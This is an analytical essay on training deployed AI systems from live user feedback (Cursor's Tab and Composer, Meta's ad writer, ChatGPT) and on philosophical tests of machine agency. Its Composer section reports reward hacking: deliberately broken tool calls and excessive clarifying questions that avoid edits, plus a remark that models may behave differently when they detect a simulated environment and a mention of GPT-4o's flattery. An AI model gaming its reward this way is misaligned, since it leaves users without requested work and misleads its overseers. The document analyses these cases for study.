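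A chatbot also has richer context than LinUCB, which had six numbers for each visitor. It has everything the user has written in the conversation and sometimes a record of earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can infer from a conversation what kind of answer a user will reward. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, draws on more of the information ChatGPT has about the user.

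GPT-4o had only five major updates in about a year, whereas MSN's servers received a new policy every five minutes. The served model could not learn from the complaints on the last weekend of April, so people had to notice the problem and reverse the release. The slower pace gives people time to inspect each version, but it also means that one wrong decision reaches every user at once. The company behind the code editor Cursor retrains one of its models on data from live use far more often.

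One part of ChatGPT does resemble MSN's bandit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router decides for each request whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals including how often users prefer the responses, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. Like the bandit, the router chooses from a short list that people have approved, and it can't write an answer itself.

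## Cursor's code suggestions: retraining on accepted and rejected edits

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit, such as the rest of a line or a matching change further down the file. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how Cursor retrains the model on these responses throughout the day.

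Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each request has the form of a contextual bandit problem. The context is the current state of the code, including the latest edits, and the action is to show a particular suggestion or none. The reward depends on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion.

### When silence is the best action

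Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what they will type next. One solution is a separate filter to hold back suggestions that are likely to be unwanted. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

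Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stay silent. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. At a 40% chance the expected reward is 0.15, so Tab should show the suggestion. At 10% it is −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. For any other threshold τ, the designers could use a reward of 1 − τ for an accepted suggestion and −τ for a rejected one.

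A threshold of 25% means that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. The designers chose this ratio by judgement, and they can't tell from the log of acceptances whether it is right. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

### Why the data must be fresh

LinUCB calculated a score for every article in the pool. Tab can't score every possible piece of code, so Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights directly. If π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in context s, and J(θ) is its average reward, then

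∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest. For each request in a large batch of live requests, the training program makes the model's action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. Averaged over the batch, these changes estimate the direction that raises the average reward.

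The formula holds only if the actions come from the current model. Suppose that in some situation Tab makes a suggestion with probability q, and programmers accept 15% of these suggestions. The average reward is then −0.1q, which falls at a rate of 0.1 as q rises. Suppose also that q has already fallen to 20%, but the data come from an older version with q = 80%. The batch then contains four times as many rejected suggestions as the current model would produce, and the formula estimates the rate as 0.4. The resulting update is four times too large and may overshoot.

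Inverse propensity scoring is impractical for long pieces of text, so Cursor deploys each new version to users and collects new data before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which is slower than MSN's five-minute redeployment but very fast for a language model.

Tab also explores less when it withholds suggestions. If it rarely makes them in some programming language, it gets little data on whether users would now accept them.

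Jain and colleagues report that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor measured both figures itself and published no absolute rates or margins of error. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The suggestions need not have improved much, because dropping 21% of them would raise the accept rate by 27% if users would have rejected all of those dropped. The figures are consistent with a model that mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which was what Cursor wanted.

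### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version.
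2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of coding tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an answer.

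Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so live data correct errors that simulations introduce. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behave differently. But live training is inefficient, because a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a real request yields only one. Live training also couldn't build a model from scratch, because users would abandon a bad model before it had learned anything.

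Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, so the first two gains could be smaller than reported.

### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

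The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. On tasks Composer was likely to get wrong, a normal attempt usually received a negative reward, which an attempt with an invalid call avoided. Composer began to make invalid calls on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

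Jackson and colleagues say that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but the policy-gradient formula can explain this without intention. A discarded example can't reinforce anything, but each failed attempt makes normal attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the broken calls, which aren't penalized, become more likely.

In the second case, part of the reward was based on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits dropped. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward, though the post doesn't describe the change.

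Both hacks work for the same reason as Tab's threshold, which is that an action with zero reward beats one with a negative expected reward. Tab is meant to behave this way, because the programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for work and doesn't get it.

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training, but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get things done. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The weak point is that the reward may not capture what users want. The rewards in the second case already came from live use, and engineers still had to spot the problem on a chart. That problem was also easy to spot, since users notice when an agent stops editing. They are less likely to complain about a fault they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

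### What acceptance misses

A programmer can accept a suggestion in a second, before running the code. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) examined how people used Amazon's coding assistant in three programming tasks. In the first task, 39% of the lines they accepted remained unedited in the finished program, compared with 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The study suggests that participants grew more confident in the assistant, though the later tasks may also have suited the assistant better. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) recorded 71 cases in which students accepted a suggestion slowly. In 53 of them, the student immediately changed the code.

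*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites research in which acceptance of suggestions correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers who accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. Rewarding a model for acceptance therefore favors making more suggestions to people who accept almost anything, whether or not the code is good.

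The simplified Tab reward also favours easy suggestions. Suppose programmers accept the end of an obvious line 60% of the time and a useful ten-line function 30% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.05, although the function saves far more work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports this problem with the original Copilot, which GitHub had optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and added a measure of how many accepted characters users keep.

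Acceptance and retention can move separately, as two Copilot experiments in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) illustrate. In one, Microsoft replaced two models with a single new one. In the other, it made users wait for a complete suggestion instead of showing the first part as it arrived. The table gives the changes per user, with 95% margins of error:

| | Accepted suggestions | Accepted characters kept after 30 seconds |
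|---|---|---|
| Single new model | +2.9% (±7.5) | −13.3% (±7.5) |
| Waiting for the complete suggestion | −10.2% (±5.4) | −1.3% (±5.5) |

A team that looked only at acceptances would have missed that users kept less of the new model's code. Waiting reduced acceptances by a tenth, with no detectable change in the amount of code kept. Microsoft released the new model only together with changes to the editor, including one that stops ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. With those changes, the drop in characters kept was 3.3% and no longer statistically significant.

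Counting characters also has a loophole, because longer suggestions leave more characters in the code. An early version of Copilot's completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, tended to produce long completions padded with comments. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments.

Composer measures whether edits stay in the codebase, which gives a longer-term signal than a keypress. But a security flaw can stay in the code for months before anyone finds it, and until then the edit counts as a success. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to reveal most such flaws. They expect agents to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback less frequent but let users judge a finished piece of work. That would make the reward more meaningful, though Cassano points out that longer tasks make it harder to work out which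 step deserves the credit.

### Meta's ad writer

Meta has trained a language model on clicks, in a much slower loop. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which generates variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit them and choose up to five versions to run.

Cursor trains on users' reactions to the current model, but Meta started from old ads written by people. It collected about 7 million pairs that differed only in their main text, and trained a reward model to predict which of the two had the higher click-through rate. On new pairs the reward model was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AdLlama then learned to write texts y for an original ad x that maximize

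r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

where r is the predicted appeal, KL measures how far AdLlama has moved from a reference model, and β and α are weights. The last term counteracts a tendency to write ever longer ads.

Training eventually went wrong, as one would expect with such a weak predictor. The predicted scores kept rising, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues went back to an earlier copy of the model, which they chose using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

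Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% after adjusting for differences between advertisers. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so a gain is likely but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, although the number of ads stayed the same.

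The test used real clicks, which rules out AdLlama having only exploited errors in the reward model. But advertisers mostly want sales, and Meta used clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Jiang and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. They don't report purchases, so their claim depends on the extra clicks leading to sales about as often as the others.

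AdLlama completed only one round of training. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the next version on the results of AdLlama's own ads, which would bring it closer to Cursor's loop and let it try styles that no advertiser had used. Advertisers would still have to approve each text before it ran.

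## How much agency each system has

LinUCB picks one headline from a short list, while Composer edits a programmer's files over many steps. Whether either is an agent depends on the definition, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, notes that none is widely accepted. It also depends on whether "the system" means the served model, the loop, or the loop and its team.

### Search over scored options

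*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

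Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search for better parameters. The learning step at MSN clearly qualifies, since it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward. LinUCB is a harder case because it calculates each article's weights with the formula θ = A⁻¹b, which gives the best fit directly, without trying alternatives.

It is also unclear whether a served model searches when it scores 20 articles and picks the highest. The articles are possible outputs, the program evaluates every one, and the score is an explicit formula, so the definition seems to fit. But an image classifier typically also scores every label and picks the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. The two scores do differ, since a bandit's predicts the result of an action and a classifier's only estimates whether a label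 is correct, but that difference isn't part of the definition.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "hard-coded optimization" for a related design, in which programmers write the search and the learned part supplies only the objective. LinUCB resembles this because its programmers wrote the instruction to take the highest score, and only the weights come from data. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned model a "mesa-optimizer" if it runs its own search because training favoured a model that did. LinUCB is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, even if taking a maximum counts as a search.

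The dispute matters less once we compare how much optimization each step does. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, the number of times a process halves the set of possibilities. Picking one of 20 articles takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Picking one policy that assigns an article to each of 1,000 kinds of visitor would take about 4,300 bits. Nearly all of the optimization on a news page therefore happens when the system learns its policy.

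The definition is hard to apply to language models. ChatGPT or Composer may have learned to run some kind of internal search, but researchers can't yet reliably tell this from a network's weights.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts from behaviour instead. An optimizing system tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the right answer. By this definition, a fixed neural network that recognises faces is not an optimizing system.

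Suppose someone overwrites the weights of MSN's policy with random numbers. The served model will choose stories badly for as long as it is in use, but the loop will recover because a third of visits still get a random story and the learning step can train on the results. Based on the log estimate for an untrained policy, the retrained policy would overtake the editors' ranking again after about 65,000 visits.

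LinUCB recovers if a fault overwrites an article's weights, because it recalculates them from A and b for every visitor. Overwriting A and b can do lasting damage. In the version with a single feature, suppose a fault adds a million false showings without a click to a good article's record. The article's score falls to about 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001. As long as any other article has a click rate of a few per cent, LinUCB won't show the good article again, so it collects no data that could correct the record. The page recovers only when editors replace the article.

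The target also changes with the news, because the best policy depends on the day's stories. It therefore has to be something like "policies that get nearly as many clicks as the current stories allow". Flint allows for targets without a fixed end point, such as a person's bank balance, which can always be higher.

His account also includes retargetability, meaning that a very small change can give the system a new target. A ball rolling into a valley lacks this property, because someone would have to reshape the valley to redirect the ball. A bandit is highly retargetable, since the same loop moves towards a different policy if the team replaces clicks with reading time in the reward.

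### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that people can explain the same thing in several ways. With the physical stance, they predict its behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics. With the intentional stance, they predict it by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. If both are equally likely to begin with, then

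P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals an agent might have, and M_d is its average probability over all possible devices. Both averages can give more weight to simpler candidates.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 200 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device.

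A thermostat is a borderline case of agency, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but it is less of a borderline case because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

How much agency the served model on a news page has depends on the observer. A table of its choices for 1,000 kinds of visitor takes the 4,300 bits calculated above. "It picks the story most likely to get a click" is far shorter, but it predicts the choices only if the observer already knows what each kind of visitor clicks on. An editor who knows the audience well might find the goal more useful than the table, but a stranger wouldn't. For someone with the code, LinUCB's five steps are more useful than either, because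 they are short and predict which unpopular story it will try next, which the goal does not. LinUCB is therefore close to the thermostat in agency.

ChatGPT and Composer are closer to AlphaGo's network. Nobody can predict ChatGPT's answers by reading its weights, but the assumption that it gives answers users like is a rough, useful guide. That assumption would have predicted some of its flattery in April 2025.

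So far Orseau and colleagues have shown only that the calculation works in a toy setting. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on the idea, testing it in more complex environments and examining the internals of a policy.

### Three changes to a news bandit

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A method that considers only what a system does can mistake luck for purpose. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but won't change if the pipe gets wider.

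The simplest agent in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and another to its right. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that learns from repeated trials will go left, provided the change lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it.

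A thermostat alone is not an agent by the same test, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also regard the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

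A news bandit keeps both in daily use. Take a page where the election story gets clicks from 5% of visitors, the football story from 4% and the recipe from 3%. The page uses ε-greedy, averages the rewards of all past records, and puts a new copy of the policy into service every five minutes. The table shows which parts would adapt to three changes:

| Change | Served model | Loop | Loop with its team |
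|---|---|---|---|
| The software reverses the click signal | No | Yes, it switches to the recipe | Yes, the team repairs the signal |
| Rewards arrive a day late | No | Only if its timer waits long enough | Yes, the team changes the timer |
| Today's story alters tomorrow's interests | No | No | Yes, if the team runs a long test |

The served model fails every time because nothing changes it while it is in use.

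Suppose the software begins to record a click as 0 and a visit without a click as 1. The average rewards become 95% for the election story, 96% for football and 97% for the recipe, so the least popular story now earns the most. If the page had 100,000 visits before the change, then after m more visits the average for the election story is

(100,000 × 0.05 + m × 0.95) / (100,000 + m)

The recipe's figures are 0.03 and 0.97 instead of 0.05 and 0.95. Ignoring chance, the two averages are equal at m = 100,000, and after that the loop shows the recipe. A loop that gave more weight to recent records would switch sooner. The team, however, would see its real click rate fall and repair the software, which would bring the election story back.

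Suppose the site still records clicks correctly but turns the link under each story into a button for seeing fewer such stories. The loop would keep maximizing clicks and so learn to show people what they like least, until the team changed the reward. To pass Kenton and colleagues' test for valuing a quantity for its own sake, an agent must still adapt to changes in that quantity after someone has cut off all its further effects. The loop passes this test for the recorded reward but not for whether readers leave well informed.

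A day's delay doesn't change which story is best, so even a perfect agent would have no reason to change its choice. To test adaptation, suppose that commuters also lose interest in the election that day and football becomes the best story. If the page closes each record after ten minutes, as MSN's does, every new record has a reward of 0. All the averages fall in proportion, and the election story stays on top. With a 25-hour timer, the loop does learn that football is now best, but by then the editors may have replaced the story. Once the team notices that the log contains no clicks, it can lengthen the timer or choose a faster signal.

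For the last change, suppose that people who see the recipe are 3 percentage points more likely to click on any story the next day. Daily visitors who always get the election story click 5% of the time. Those who always get the recipe click 3% of the time on the first day and 6% from then on, so the recipe is better in the long run. The loop's comparison is different:

| | Election story | Recipe |
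|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw the recipe yesterday | 8% | 6% |
| Other readers | 5% | 3% |

The election story is 2 points ahead in both groups, so a myopic loop keeps showing it. A myopic learner can fail to behave this way when it can't observe its own earlier actions, as the simulated learner that sometimes kept cooperating shows. Suppose the team tests a version that always shows the recipe, and keeps each reader in the same version for a month. The recipe version gets clicks nearly 6% of the time, against 5% for the loop, and the team ships it, perhaps without knowing why it got more clicks.

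Kenton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a proposal for a safer recommender, which would learn from clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of from real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a recommender has no incentive to influence opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually fit user models to past data. A change in how people react to recommended content would then change the predicted clicks and, through them, the policy. They take this kind of adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence.

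By that standard, the myopic news loop influences readers in a goal-directed way when the influence acts before the click. If angry headlines start to draw more clicks, the loop will show more of them. It doesn't select headlines for effects that appear only the next day, so it is a poor example of the deliberate polarization that Russell described.

### Where the system ends

Most of these results depend on whether the learning step counts as part of the system. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the learning algorithm from the model it produces, and say that the model's output no longer depends on the training objective once training ends. In a live bandit, training continues during use. Each MSN policy runs for five minutes, and the clicks it gets help determine the next policy.

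It is reasonable to count the learning step as part of the system if it runs by itself within the period one wants to explain. The served model is enough to predict MSN's page for the next minute, but tomorrow's page depends on the learning loop. LinUCB updates after every visitor, so it hardly has a fixed served model. GPT-4o usually went months between major updates, and people decided when to release each one, so the learning step wasn't part of what a user dealt with on a given day.

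*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such choices are unavoidable. In their account, agency requires a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame. For example, a fixed policy that shows football to sports fans and the election to everyone else is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Whether a system has a goal also depends on such a choice, since one can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of 20°.

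Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method. For example, if an analyst leaves the recorded reward out of the list of variables, the method will identify clicks as the loop's objective. But these examples don't fully support Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. A frame that leaves out MSN's learning step predicts tomorrow's page badly, which is a good reason to reject it for that purpose.

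The system's boundary is hardest to draw for an A/B platform. If a bug reverses the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the software will report the worse version as the winner. If the company ships winners automatically, the platform adapts to its recorded reward as a two-armed bandit does. If a manager approves each launch, she may notice that something is wrong. In either case, the software can't respond when both versions are bad, because it has no third version to try. A third version has to come from people or, as at YouTube and Kuaishou, from language models.

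Flint suggests that the question of which part of a system does the optimizing may have no answer. Someone who works to make money needs a liver, but it would be odd to say that the liver is pursuing money. Bing's software depends on engineers to write new versions of the product, and they couldn't detect gains of 0.1% without the software. Flint's view seems right as an account of how Bing improves. It is less helpful after a harmful launch, when someone has to explain the decision and make sure it doesn't happen again, because only the people involved can do that.

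### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't try to divide systems into agents and non-agents. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, when people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it
- directness of impact, when its actions affect the world without a person in between
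- goal-directedness, when it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a measurable objective
- long-term planning, when its decisions depend on one another over time or it makes predictions far ahead.

A news bandit is strongly goal-directed, and its choices reach readers directly. But its designers specify nearly everything except which story suits which reader, and it doesn't plan. Composer has more of every characteristic except perhaps goal-directedness. It gets a request in ordinary language, works out the steps itself, and carries them out on the programmer's files. ChatGPT is in between, because its answers mostly affect the world through the people who read them. According to Chan and colleagues, many factory robots work without supervision but still have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making.

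On this view, the news loops are agents, but only to a low degree. Chan and colleagues use the word partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. Control is limited in this way at MSN, where editors approve the stories but nobody decides which visitor gets which one. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who rule out machine agency in advance won't recognise when they are giving up their own agency.

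The opposing view is that "agent" adds nothing to a description of the feedback. The three changes to the news page support this, because every result followed from what the loop records, how long it waits and how far ahead it credits outcomes to a choice. Nobody could have learned from the word "agent" that a ten-minute timer stops the loop from adapting to late clicks, and the word might have wrongly suggested that the loop would try to influence tomorrow's readers.

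Some critics object that talk of AI agency hides the people responsible, such as those who chose clicks as the reward. Chan and colleagues share this concern but reject the objection because they separate agency from responsibility. They note that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

For LinUCB and MSN, a description of the feedback is better than one in terms of agency because it is short and more exact. The case for using the word "agency" is stronger with Composer, because nobody has a comparably short account of how its weights produce an edit, and the user's request is often the best basis for predicting what it will do. Even so, the reward rule explained Composer's broken tool calls without assuming that it intended to break them.

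### The cases compared

Each entry in the middle four columns gives the smallest part of the system that meets the criterion. "Team" means the loop with its team. The last column rates the software without its team on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, and these ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Searches over scored options | Returns after a disturbance | Easier to predict from a goal | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Degree of agency |
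|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB at Yahoo | Disputed | Loop | Borderline | Loop | Low |
| MSN's Decision Service | Loop | Loop | Borderline | Loop | Low |
| Bing's A/B platform | Team | Team | Team | Team | Very low |
| Google's search ads | Team | Team | Team | Team | Low |
| Simulated recommenders with an outer loop | Loop | Loop | Loop | Loop | Low |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Team | Team | Served model | Team | Medium |
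| Cursor's Tab | Loop | Loop | Served model | Loop | Low to medium |
| Cursor's Composer | Loop | Served model, within a task | Served model | Served model, within a task | High |

LinUCB, MSN and Google's ads each rank their options by a score, so if taking a maximum counts as a search, the first entry for each becomes "served model". Bing's entry on adaptation becomes "loop" if the company ships winning variants automatically.

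For Google's ads, a boundary that leaves out the people who ran the long-term experiments also leaves out any adaptation to what users learn.

The adaptation entry for the simulated recommenders includes later effects, such as changes in the users, only because the loop being assessed includes the outer loop.

OpenAI launched the April version of ChatGPT partly because of user approval, so the version it later restored had probably scored lower on that measure. The rollback therefore returned the system to the team's target rather than the one in the A/B test.

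Cursor's loops recover only from small disturbances, since users would probably abandon a badly damaged model before it could relearn. Within a task, Composer can do more than a frozen bandit. If a test fails or a file changes, it can read the result and try something else. If a user tells it in plain language that a command now deletes files, it will probably choose another command, although its weights stay the same. This counts as adaptation if we look at Composer's behaviour over the whole session, but not if we define the policy as a fixed mapping from text to actions.
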